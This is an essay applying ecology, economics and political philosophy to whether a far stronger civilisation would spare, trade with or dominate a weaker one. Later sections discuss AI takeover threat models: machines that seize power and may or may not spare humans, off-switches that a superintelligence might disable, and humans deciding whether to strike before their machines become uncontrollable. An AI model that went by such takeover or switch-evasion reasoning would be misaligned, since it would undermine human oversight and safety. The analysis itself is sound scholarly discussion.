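On Daphne Major, the medium ground finches still had smaller beaks when fieldwork ended in 2012. The change after the 1977 drought did not last as long. According to *Fluctuating selection*, a review of such reversals, heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and within a few years beaks had returned to roughly their earlier size.

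A third population also moved into the gap between the two species. The Grants told Sridhar about the "Big Birds", descendants of an unusually large finch, probably a hybrid, that reached the island in 1981. They flourished after the drought partly because fewer medium ground finches were competing with them for large seeds. They also eat small seeds and cactus, so their diet overlaps with the other finches' diets. Similarly, if a civilisation gave up a contested resource to avoid a rival, a newcomer might take it and want other resources too.

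Civilisations can change their needs far more easily than finches can change their beaks. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems*, which applies coexistence theory to groups of salmon fishers in Alaska, distinguishes the niche a species occupies now from the range of conditions in which it could survive. For a civilisation that can travel between stars, that range may be enormous. Durkheim saw a similar difference between bodies and societies, since a cell's function is fixed from birth but a person can change occupation, as when a chemist becomes a biologist.

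Small changes in what each side needs could matter a great deal when one side is much fitter than the other. Suppose the stronger side is 100 times as fit and the overlap in their needs starts at 0.001, a tenth of the level at which the weaker side dies out. If the overlap doubles every century, it will reach that level in about 330 years. If the two are 200 light years apart, a complaint and its reply would take at least 400 years.

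The American writer Andrew Schmookler thinks that competition between societies tends to destroy their differences. Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, they can all have it. But if just one sets out to conquer the rest, each threatened tribe faces one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the difference |
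|---|---|
| Destruction | The aggressor's people and way of life replace the tribe's |
| Absorption | The tribe's members survive, but the aggressor remakes their society to serve it |
| Withdrawal | The tribe keeps its ways in a worse place, and the aggressor takes the land it left |
| Imitation | The tribe stays independent by becoming more like the aggressor |

Schmookler concludes that in every case "the ways of power are spread throughout the system".

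Competition made the finches less alike, but Schmookler expects it to make societies more alike. His explanation is that animals pursue their interests within limits that evolution has set, whereas a civilised society can keep expanding by inventing new ways to travel, communicate and govern. Another, simpler reason is that several kinds of beak can succeed because seeds come in several sizes, but there may be only a few good ways to win a war.

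A wide power gap makes the parable bleaker. Schmookler argues that conquerors transform the conquered most when they won because their culture was much better at generating power. He also writes that a confrontation with a more powerful society "can only be postponed, not canceled". Asian societies were far enough away to carry on as before while European states fought one another and grew stronger, but European power eventually reached them.

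His example of imitation, in an essay for OpEdNews, is Japan in the late nineteenth century. Japan had watched European powers divide up much of Asia, and it industrialised to avoid the same fate. It kept its independence, but its new industries and forces needed iron, coal and oil from abroad. That need made Japan a rival of the European empires for the same resources and helped drive its later conquests.

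Chesson's condition suggests that imitation can either help or hurt the weaker side. Imitation narrows the gap in fitness, but it may also remove the difference in needs that lets the two sides coexist. Suppose the stronger side is ten times as fit and the overlap in needs is 0.05. The weaker side then keeps about half of the numbers it would have alone. If copying its rival reduces the fitness ratio to two and raises the overlap to 0.2, it keeps about 62%. If the overlap instead rises to 0.6, it dies out. The weaker side should therefore copy the stronger side's abilities without acquiring its needs, which the Japanese example suggests is hard to do.

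The parable depends on an aggressor that wants what its neighbours have. By Schmookler's account, power becomes important when two parties want the same thing and can't both have it. Tribes with entirely separate needs would not have this reason to start a struggle, but one tribe that needs what the others have is enough to start one. If each of twenty neighbours had a 5% chance of developing a use for what the others live on, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%.

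Schmookler also says that power is only one of the forces that shape history. Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them. This kind of spread is less sinister, but it makes differences between civilisations no more likely to last. A weaker civilisation might happily adopt a stronger one's medicines and machines, and eventually need the same resources to run those machines.

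### Who would preserve them

If the differences won't last on their own, somebody has to preserve them. The stronger side could restrict itself, for example by promising never to use planets with oceans. The weaker side would then depend on a promise that the stronger could break as soon as it had a use for those planets. Alternatively, the stronger side could stop the weaker from changing, perhaps by banning certain technologies or confining it to one kind of world. It might do this out of kindness, to keep the two from becoming rivals. But if it could impose or alter these restrictions as it pleased, it would dominate the weaker side on Pettit's account.

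Durkheim listed a "forced division of labor" among the abnormal forms of specialisation. He meant arrangements such as castes, which keep people in an occupation whether or not it suits them. He thought specialisation held a society together only when people could take up work that suited their abilities, and that imposing it caused conflict. A weaker civilisation confined to the resources nobody else wanted would have similar grounds for resentment.

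The weaker side might also choose to specialise, giving up contested resources before anyone forced it to. This looks less like domination because nobody would have ordered the change, but the weaker side would still depend on the stronger side's permission if the stronger side could follow it into its new way of life whenever it liked.

Schmookler's remedy is to reduce and eventually end the anarchy between societies. In *Better Human Story 5*, he hopes for a world in which law prevails over force and a society can choose to be "weak but secure and viable". Anarchist critics saw a new danger in any central power strong enough to restrain the others. Schmookler objected to equating centralisation with tyranny in his reply to them in the *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'* (1985–87). On Pettit's account, a court could enforce a limit without dominating the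 weaker civilisation if that civilisation helped to appoint it, but not if the court answered only to the stronger side.

Even a fair court would need to decide what to protect. A rule that permanently fixed each side's needs would prevent rivalry, but it would also stop the ocean-dwellers from building on dry land, even if they came to want to. If the court let both sides change, their needs might converge again. The court could instead give each side a territory and let it use anything there, as some treaties between unequal human peoples have tried to do. The weaker civilisation would be safe even if both sides came to need the same things, but its safety would depend on the boundary and on whoever enforced it.

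## Sparing or trading with a weaker party: sunlight and ants

A boundary would be easier to keep if neither civilisation had any use for the other's territory. Ocean-dwellers and desert-dwellers may need very few of the same resources as long as both only feed themselves. But almost any project needs energy and matter. One civilisation may want them for musical instruments and another for telescopes, so two civilisations with nothing else in common may still want the same sunlight.

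*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The paper was written with powerful machines in mind, but the model fits any agent that plans ahead. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent cares how some of them end up and is indifferent to the rest, and it can use resources from one region in another. Suppose a plan in a region it doesn't care about would produce more resources than it used, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them. If the agent has enough spare resources to start the plan, carrying it out can't leave the agent worse off, and the extra resources will usually help it elsewhere. The agent therefore has no reason to leave a region alone unless it values what is there.

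The agent may use up a region's resources even if it values leaving the region untouched. If it counts the untouched region as worth 1, but could use those resources to produce something worth 2 elsewhere, it will take them. It will trade with the inhabitants only while trade brings in more than force would. The model doesn't include any other powerful agent that might object.

### One two-billionth of the Sun's light

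People who expect a far stronger civilisation to leave us alone often point out how little we use. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². With *R* at 6,400 km and *d* at 150 million km, the Earth's share is:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = 6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy.

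Yudkowsky (2024), in the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a sacrifice being small is no reason to make it. He compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share is of the Sun's output. Arnault can afford it, but that doesn't mean he will hand it over. If he gave $77 to each of a series of causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. A civilisation that did want us alive could keep us alive even if the Sun were much smaller, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

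Readers commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in question. This shows that rich people are often somewhat generous, but not that any particular stranger will benefit. Another reader pointed out that we would be asking to keep something we already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. Most humans would agree, but the distinction matters only to a civilisation that thinks the sunlight is ours.

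Sparing our sunlight might also mean giving up much more than a billionth of the available resources. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. A civilisation that wanted to take the Sun apart for its matter would have to give up nearly all of that mass to keep the Sun shining on us, unless it built us an artificial light.

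### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument covers a civilisation that doesn't care about us at all, but one that cared very slightly might behave differently. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers machines that have seized power from humans and plan to spread through the universe. Keeping humans alive would mainly delay their industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even an extremely weak preference for our survival could outweigh the loss.

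The post puts the chance that the machines would have such a preference at about 85%, and the chance that it would be too weak to save us at about one in five. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that the preference exists and is strong enough. A reader who accepted most of the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Nobody has evidence that could settle the question, and estimates for a naturally evolved civilisation would be at least as uncertain.

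Redwood Research also describes cases where slight concern would fail. An impatient civilisation might lose too much by waiting. If it valued each year at 1% less than the year before, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of everything it hoped for, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Rivalry could have a similar effect, because a civilisation that paused for a month could lose a large share to the others, even if the same delay would take almost nothing from all the expanding civilisations together. And a civilisation might mildly want to spare us but never get round to it, since large organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities.

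A stronger party that cared only slightly about humans would also favour whichever way of helping them used the fewest resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Copying their minds onto computers would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of those available, according to the post. Even strong concern might not lead to help that people want. Yudkowsky's fictional Superhappies cared about humans a great deal, but many humans still preferred death to their help.

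A civilisation with no concern for us might spare us in the hope of similar treatment from others. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a strong civilisation might someday meet an equal or a superior, and that it gives up little by sparing the weak to show it can be trusted. Suppose it sees one chance in a million that a stronger civilisation will check how it treated us, and will take everything it has if it treated us badly. Its expected loss from treating us badly is a millionth of its wealth, which is over 2,000 times the value of the Earth's sunlight.

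However, this reasoning works for almost anything a future judge might care about. Another judge might punish waste, or favour civilisations that had built gold obelisks. To act on the argument, the strong civilisation needs a reason to think that judges who reward mercy are more likely than others. One reason is that every civilisation might turn out to be weaker than some other, so each could gain from a general habit of sparing the weak. But a habit that takes a billionth of a civilisation's income is poor evidence of good character, because a ruthless civilisation that expected an inspection could adopt it too.

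### Having enough

A strong civilisation might also leave things to the weak because it has all it wants. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model an economy without property rights. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the stronger of any two agents can take whatever the weaker has without losing any resources. But each agent can consume only a limited amount.

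Suppose there are ten baskets of food and three agents who can each eat four. The strongest takes four, the next takes four, and the weakest gets the remaining two. Nobody can improve on this by taking from someone weaker, so it is stable. If the strongest could use twelve baskets, it would take all ten. The weak therefore get only what the strong cannot use. Piccione and Rubinstein defend their limit on consumption by noting that people can physically consume only so much, but they admit that people's desire for wealth has no such limit.

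A civilisation with limited wants is a safer neighbour only while it can satisfy them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* uses the example of hunger, which is cheap to satisfy and compatible with being a good person. Yet almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. Similarly, a strong civilisation with modest needs might ignore us for a million years, then take our resources the first time it couldn't meet those needs.

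Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that old civilisations would probably stop expanding long before they ran out of room. Studies find that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If a civilisation's returns followed this pattern, growing from one billion stars to two billion would benefit it no more than growing from one star to two, and at some point another star would not be worth the effort. Vallstrom thinks this could explain why we see no civilisations that have filled their galaxies.

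Diminishing returns also mean that a party with plenty loses less by sharing. In Vallstrom's example, a hunter-gatherer who has had a lucky day gives some of her food to one who found nothing. She hardly misses it, the other survives, and on a later day he can return the favour. A civilisation too weak to return favours needs the stronger one to have some concern for it, but diminishing returns reduce how much concern is needed.

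Let one unit be the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and suppose a civilisation gets a benefit of ln(*x*) from *x* units. Going from one unit to two adds 0.69 to its benefit. Once it has the Sun's whole output of 2.2 billion units, giving one up lowers its benefit by only about 0.00000000045. If it values sparing us at 0.001, it will give up that unit when it has the Sun's whole output, but not when it has only two units. But if every unit is worth the same to it, say 1, it will not spare us for a benefit of 0.001, however many units it has.

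Much therefore depends on whether the civilisation's returns from extra resources diminish. The findings about income concern individual people, but a society can use extra resources to support more people. Each of a trillion citizens might be content with a modest house while the civilisation kept expanding to house the next trillion. A civilisation that wanted as many statues of its founder as possible would have no reason to value the billionth statue less than the first. Even if the value of resources grows only logarithmically, it never stops growing, so a civilisation that had no concern for us and could take our sunlight for nothing would still gain a little by taking it.

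Some of the experiments Vallstrom cites are less reassuring than his conclusion. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept, much as a far weaker party would have to. People give away a smaller share as the sum grows. In some experiments, people also become more willing to lie as the reward grows. However, Vallstrom also cites a study in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did.

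### A few who never have enough

Even if most civilisations stop when they have enough, a few that don't could still take everything. Yudkowsky remarks that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but Elon Musk did not. If 1,000 civilisations each had an independent 99% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them would stop is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Even a contented civilisation might create something insatiable. Yudkowsky imagines a lazy person for whom the easiest option may be to build tireless genies to serve him.

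Vallstrom points out that nobody can expand exponentially for long, because each new settlement takes up space and later ones have to travel further. This limit would not protect weaker civilisations. A civilisation that spread at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in a million years, a small fraction of the solar system's age of 4.6 billion years.

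The contented majority might stop the expanders by force, but they would have to act early, since an expander's strength keeps growing while theirs stays the same. They would also need a reason to fight over places they didn't want. Vallstrom expects an old civilisation to help a weaker one if helping takes few resources and another old civilisation asks it to, but not to intervene everywhere. A war against an expander might take more resources than that.

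### Five dollars a day for a million ants

A weaker civilisation would depend less on kindness or contentment if it had something to sell. Sceptics often reply that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they misunderstand why. They picture trade as a swap of existing things, which the stronger side could take. But trade can also create something new by combining what one side needs with what the other can do. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks, chase other insects off crops or move out of our kitchens. We can't get most of these services by force, and killing a colony would get us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

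Grace estimates what it would cost to hire a colony. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so she raises the daily wage to $5. She bases the value of their work on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so the ants would be worth hiring if they saved nine minutes of sweeping a day. The numbers are rough, and Grace doesn't say how many ants it takes to strip the carcass. But sweeping floors is one of the tasks where ants have the least advantage over humans, and they would presumably be worth more working inside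 pipes.

She concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, not because they are weak, since they would be just as weak if we could hire them. If we could offer a colony a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. People have used ants to control farm pests since about 400 AD, but that job needs no instructions because it is close to what the ants would do anyway.

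One could object that ants lack more than a language. They may have no concept of a task or a payment, and Grace suggests that an ant might not have the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. A weaker civilisation could be in the same position if it couldn't grasp the ideas involved in the work the stronger one wanted. Grace answers that useful bargains can be very simple, such as "go over there and we won't kill you".

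That bargain needs few concepts, but it is also a threat. The ants gain only compared with being killed, and they would have been better off if we had never come near them. If the stronger side can decide what happens to those who refuse, it can make almost any terms look like a benefit.

Grace also concedes that the comparison with ants may be too favourable, because ants can do things that humans can't, while a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to do everything better than we could. Economists have a well-known argument that trade could continue even then.

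### Comparative advantage

The English economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with two goods and an enormous gap in ability. The table shows how many joules of energy each side needs to make one of each good.

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
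|---|---|---|
| Weaker side | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stronger side | 5 | 20 |

The stronger side is better at making both videos and hamburgers, but each video it makes uses energy that could have made four hamburgers. The weaker side gives up only one hamburger to make a video. It therefore has a comparative advantage in videos, and both sides gain if they trade each video for between one and four hamburgers.

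Suppose they agree to trade one video for two hamburgers. The weaker side uses 10,000 joules to make the video and gets hamburgers it would have needed 20,000 joules to make. The stronger side uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video it would have needed 20 joules to make. The trade saves the weaker side 10,000 joules and the stronger side 10.

Now suppose the stronger side can take the 10,000 joules instead, which is enough to make 500 videos. Trading is worth only 10 joules to it, so it would gain a thousand times as much by robbery. If it would lose only the trade by failing, it should attempt a robbery whenever the chance of success is greater than about one in a thousand.

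Robbing a weaker party usually brings losses too. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that the stronger side would have to fight people who don't want to die, break whatever laws exist, and alarm everyone else who might be next. These losses could well outweigh the value of the small amount of matter in human bodies. In the example, though, they would have to provide nearly all of the weaker side's protection. Without trade, the stronger side will refrain only if it would lose at least 10,000 joules by robbing, and trade lowers that threshold to 9,990. Trade therefore reduces the protection the weaker side needs from other sources by a tenth of one per cent.

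*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's argument assumes each country is free to refuse to trade, since both gain only compared with being left alone. If England conquered Portugal and ordered the Portuguese to make wine, it would still do best to assign each country the work that suited it, as a master would with his slaves, but England would decide what the Portuguese got in return. Horses never traded with their owners and couldn't walk away when cars replaced them.

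Even in a peaceful market, the weaker side's wages might not keep it alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not how much anyone earns. A human body uses about 8.6 million joules a day, and a human who could put all of that into making videos would produce 864. The stronger side could make 432,000 with the same energy. If humans had to buy their energy at a price close to its value to the stronger side, they couldn't earn nearly enough to live.

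The weaker side does far better if it owns the energy and its ownership is secure. The stronger side can make 2,000 hamburgers from 10,000 joules, so it would willingly give 1,000 hamburgers for that much energy. The weaker side could have earned only two by making a video. It should stop making videos and live on what it owns, like Hanson's retired humans. Without reliable law, however, the energy that would make it rich also makes it worth robbing.

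Trade gives better protection when the weaker side's wealth is hard to seize. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that most of the value of a modern nation lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage and then have to win over or rebuild. Ants would also be fairly safe from human conquest if we could hire them, because we want little from them except labour. But an employer who values a colony's work at $10 a day and pays $5 for it would still pave over the anthill if a car park there would earn more.

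### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

Humans have at least one partnership of this kind with a wild animal. The greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax, knows where the bees' nests in its home range are but has trouble getting at the wax, because bees can sting it to death. Humans can smoke out the bees and cut open the tree, but they have trouble finding the nests. A bird that wants help chatters at a person and flies from tree to tree until it reaches a nest. The people take the honey and may leave wax for the bird. In a thesis on the partnership, Lloyd-Jones (2024) emphasises that each side gets a rich food it prefers, so they don't have to compete over what they find.

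Among the Yao people of northern Mozambique, honey-hunters call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* describes how the ecologist Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues tested whether the birds respond to the call itself or to any human noise. Spottiswoode walked with two Yao hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a loudspeaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was either the honey-hunting call, a Yao person saying words such as "honeyguide" or their own name, or a dove.

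Honeyguides joined about two-thirds of the searches with the special call, a quarter of those with spoken words and a third of those with dove sounds. Spottiswoode and colleagues, in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), report these results:

| | Honey-hunting call | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a honeyguide guides the hunters | 66% | About 33% |
| Chance of being guided and finding a nest | 54% | 17% |

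The other recordings were about as loud, so volume doesn't explain the difference. The birds seem to treat the call as a sign that this human is looking for honey. The experiment doesn't show how they come to know this, though Spottiswoode suspects that honeyguides in different parts of Africa respond to the calls local people use, such as the whistles of Hadza hunters in Tanzania.

The birds' own signals are reliable too. *Honeyguides and humans* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reports that, over 58 journeys, the average difference between the direction in which a bird first led people and the direction of the nest was only 1.7 degrees. In ordinary hunting, 73 of 97 trips guided by a bird led to at least one nest.

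Honeyguides support Grace's claim that a very unequal exchange needs little shared language. One call and some chattering are enough, and neither side has to make a promise or understand what the other is thinking. The exchange also fits her account of what the strong can't steal, because a hunter who catches a honeyguide still doesn't know where the bees are.

The humans, however, set the terms. The Yao put wax on a bed of leaves for the bird. The Hadza bury or burn much of it, because they believe a hungry bird will lead them to another nest. Brian Wood, an anthropologist who studies the Hadza, told the American broadcaster VOA that the relationship involves "both mutualism and manipulation". The Hadza arrangement would do badly on Baier's test, since it works partly because the bird doesn't know what happens to the wax. The bird can't bargain for a larger share. It can only respond by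 refusing to guide, and if the Hadza are right, hunger makes it less likely to refuse.

The partnership may be very old. Written accounts go back to 1588, and Science News quotes the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's view that it could have begun at least a million years ago, when humans had fire and tools for chopping. But VOA reports that honey-hunting is now in decline because people can easily buy honey and sugar in shops. The honeyguides are as skilled and honest as ever, and the hunters have no quarrel with them, but people now have an easier source of sweet food and the birds have nothing else to offer them.

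## Promises from a superior power: superintelligent machines and humanity

Honeyguides, birds that lead people to wild bees' nests, can't hold honey-hunters to their arrangement now that people can buy sugar. A weaker civilisation would be safer if a stronger one could promise to keep treating it well after it stopped being useful, and if the weaker one had good reason to believe the promise.

Philosophers have argued most directly about a benevolent superior when discussing artificial superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking. Marvin Minsky, a founder of research on artificial intelligence, said in 1970 that if computers took control we would survive "at their sufferance", and that with luck they might keep us as pets. Many later writers have asked how to build a machine that would stay friendly to us, but Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will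 still be our master* that friendliness would not be enough.

### Sparrow's case against a kind master

Sparrow relies on Pettit's account of domination. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
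5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues mainly that a friendly machine's power would be arbitrary, even though the machine would act only in our interests. He compares it to a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. In his view, power is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for the machine to ask us what we wanted, listen to our reasons and carry out our decisions, because power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and if they remain unconvinced, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, however patiently it explained itself.

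A designer might instead try to make a machine that would never want to harm us. Sparrow replies that it could still harm us if it did want to, so we would remain subject to its will. We would be free only if it couldn't act against our interests, presumably because its design ruled out any desire to. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with it would count as an agent. Fixed motives would also be risky, because the machine's idea of what is good for us might come to differ from ours and it couldn't correct the mistake.

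Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People under a superintelligence would have reason to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. However, these effects depend partly on doubt about the machine's goodwill. People who were certain of its goodwill might not flatter it, though on Pettit's account it would dominate them just as much.

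Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to stop research that might produce it. People who discovered a superior alien civilisation would not have that option.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument works equally well against a benevolent God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. We couldn't overthrow such a God or look God in the eye as equals, and God's goodness would give us no more control than a machine's friendliness would. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who hope that God exists, whether or not they believe it, have to reject one of the argument's premises.

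Luck is less worried than Sparrow about whether a being with fixed motives could be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. This answers Sparrow's doubt about whether built-in friendliness makes sense, but not his doubt about whether anyone could build it.

Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, or at least that we should want as much freedom as possible. Luck imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity grow rich. In both, humanity becomes decadent, fears for its luxuries and decides to strike any alien civilisation that has a comparable machine or soon will. In the first, the machine can't act against our interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against our interests and stops us. Luck thinks the second future is clearly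 better, even though the machine dominates us. Luck says we should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving someone able to stop us when stopping us is right.

Family life offers some support for depending on a power that nobody fully controls. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power of this kind over their children, because removing it would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care.

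Sparrow and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but they disagree about how much freedom matters. The claim that "we should want to be free" is hard to deny if it means only that freedom is one good among others, but then domination is just one reason against the machine, and other reasons could outweigh it. If the claim means that freedom outweighs everything else, Luck's murderous humans are a good counterexample. Sparrow doesn't seem to hold this stronger view, since he allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become a machine's pets.

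However, Luck's example shows only that somebody should be able to stop humanity. A court could do this without dominating anyone, if humans and their neighbours all had a say in running it. An uncontrolled guardian is better only where no such court would work. The comparison with parents also has limits, as Luck partly admits. Children grow up, and outsiders can step in when parents are cruel, but a much weaker civilisation might never catch up and might have no outsiders to turn to.

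Luck ends by extending the argument to an alien civilisation that could interfere with us but is benevolent enough to do so only when it would be right. Luck thinks it would be self-centred to wish that no such civilisation existed. That seems correct, but the weaker side also needs to know whether its neighbour is that benevolent. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be.

### How a master could give up its power

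If domination depends on what a superior power can do, the power has to change what it can do in order to stop dominating, because becoming kinder is not enough.

The stronger side could divide its power. If an attack on the weaker side needed the agreement of four separate bodies, and each independently refused half the time, at least one would refuse about 94% of the time. But bodies in the same civilisation tend to share interests and fears, and they could agree to merge again. Replacing one of Pettit's doorkeepers with four makes the doors less likely to shut, but you still need their permission to walk through. You become freer only if you help to choose at least one of them and the others can't dismiss that one.

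A superior power could also give the weaker side something to withhold or enforce. Sparrow wants the weaker side to be able to overthrow the stronger, but a much smaller threat could be enough to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that humans could keep a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips in an emergency. This might harm machines far more than humans, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware.

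Even an unreliable off-switch could deter a machine from seizing power. If the machine would gain 10 by seizing power and lose 100 if humans switched it off, a switch that worked more than one time in eleven would be enough. But a superintelligence might find the switch and disable it. Sparrow notes that writers on the subject usually assume it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. A superior power that wanted to bind itself to its promises would therefore have to give up something it couldn't take back.

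Finally, a superior power could disable its own means of attack. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war wastes resources, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

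Surprise is what makes the gunslingers dangerous to each other. Suppose a strong and a weak civilisation are dividing a prize worth 1. Let *p*₁ be the strong side's chance of winning a war if it strikes first, and *p*₂ its chance if the weak side does. If war costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂, Fearon's condition for a peace that neither wants to break is:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ < *c*₁ + *c*₂

In a hypothetical war, the strong side wins 95% of the time if it strikes first and 85% if it strikes second. By fighting, it loses 0.01 of the prize's value and the weak side loses 0.04. No stable peace is possible, because the 0.10 advantage of striking first exceeds the combined loss of 0.05. If the strong side scraps its surprise weapons and its chance of winning when it strikes first falls to 88%, the advantage shrinks to 0.03 and a stable peace becomes possible. The terms would still be harsh and unequal, since the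 strong side will attack unless it gets at least 0.87 of the prize, while the weak side will attack unless it gets at least 0.11.

A superior power can also rebuild weapons it has scrapped. If rebuilding takes ten years and the new weapons travel at nearly the speed of light, a distant neighbour gets about ten years' warning.

### Gestures that an aggressor would not make

Disarming may also be evidence of good intentions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a signal of restraint reassures others only if an aggressor would lose too much by sending it.

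In the original assurance game, a peaceful side gets 4 if its neighbour trusts it and both hold back, but 2 if they fight, so that trust is worth 2 to it. An aggressor gets 3 by attacking a trusting neighbour and 2 by attacking a wary one, so trust is worth only 1 to it. A gesture that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.5 is therefore worthwhile for the peaceful side but not for the aggressor, and the neighbour can reasonably take it as evidence of peaceful intentions. A gesture that lowers the payoff by only 0.5 is worthwhile for both, so the neighbour can't use it to tell them apart.

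Fearon describes the same logic for threats. Mobilising troops is better evidence of resolve than a warning from an ambassador, because it creates a risk of war that a less determined state might not accept.

A greedy aggressor is harder to expose. Suppose it gets 5 from attacking a trusting neighbour and 2 from fighting one that doesn't trust it. Trust is then worth 3 to the aggressor, and it will accept a bigger loss than the peaceful side would to earn that trust. A gesture that exposes it therefore has to hurt aggressors more. Suppose scrapping surprise weapons sets either side back 0.5 and reduces the value of attacking a trusting neighbour to 2. An aggressor that scrapped them would end up with 1.5, less than the 2 it gets by keeping them and fighting, while the peaceful side would still get 3.5 from peace.

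A large power gap makes convincing gestures rare. Destroying nine-tenths of its fleet may not prove that a civilisation is peaceful, because an aggressor might do the same if the remaining tenth could still conquer its neighbour. The weaker side would need to know what the stronger side could still do, and it might not understand the technology well enough to judge. Even a convincing gesture is evidence only of what the stronger side wants now, which may change with circumstances.

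### Promises that fall due after power has shifted

Fearon shows that two sides can go to war even when they understand each other perfectly, because of the commitment problem. Powell (2006) finds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power cause much of this problem.

Suppose two sides divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. A war in either period decides who holds the prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting it. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.2 later. Humanity might be in this position if it can still switch off its machines but expects them to become too powerful to control.

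If the declining side fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 2 over both periods. Fighting is therefore worth 1.4, or 1.3 after the war's cost of 0.1. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get now is the whole of this period's prize, worth 1. Fighting later would bring it only 0.1 (0.2 minus the same cost), so a rising side that can dictate terms will offer it just 0.1 then. Peace is worth at most 1.1 in total, so the declining side attacks now.

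A binding promise of 0.4 in the second period would make both sides better off than war:

| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, if the rising side later dictates terms | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 0.4 later | 1.4 | 0.6 |

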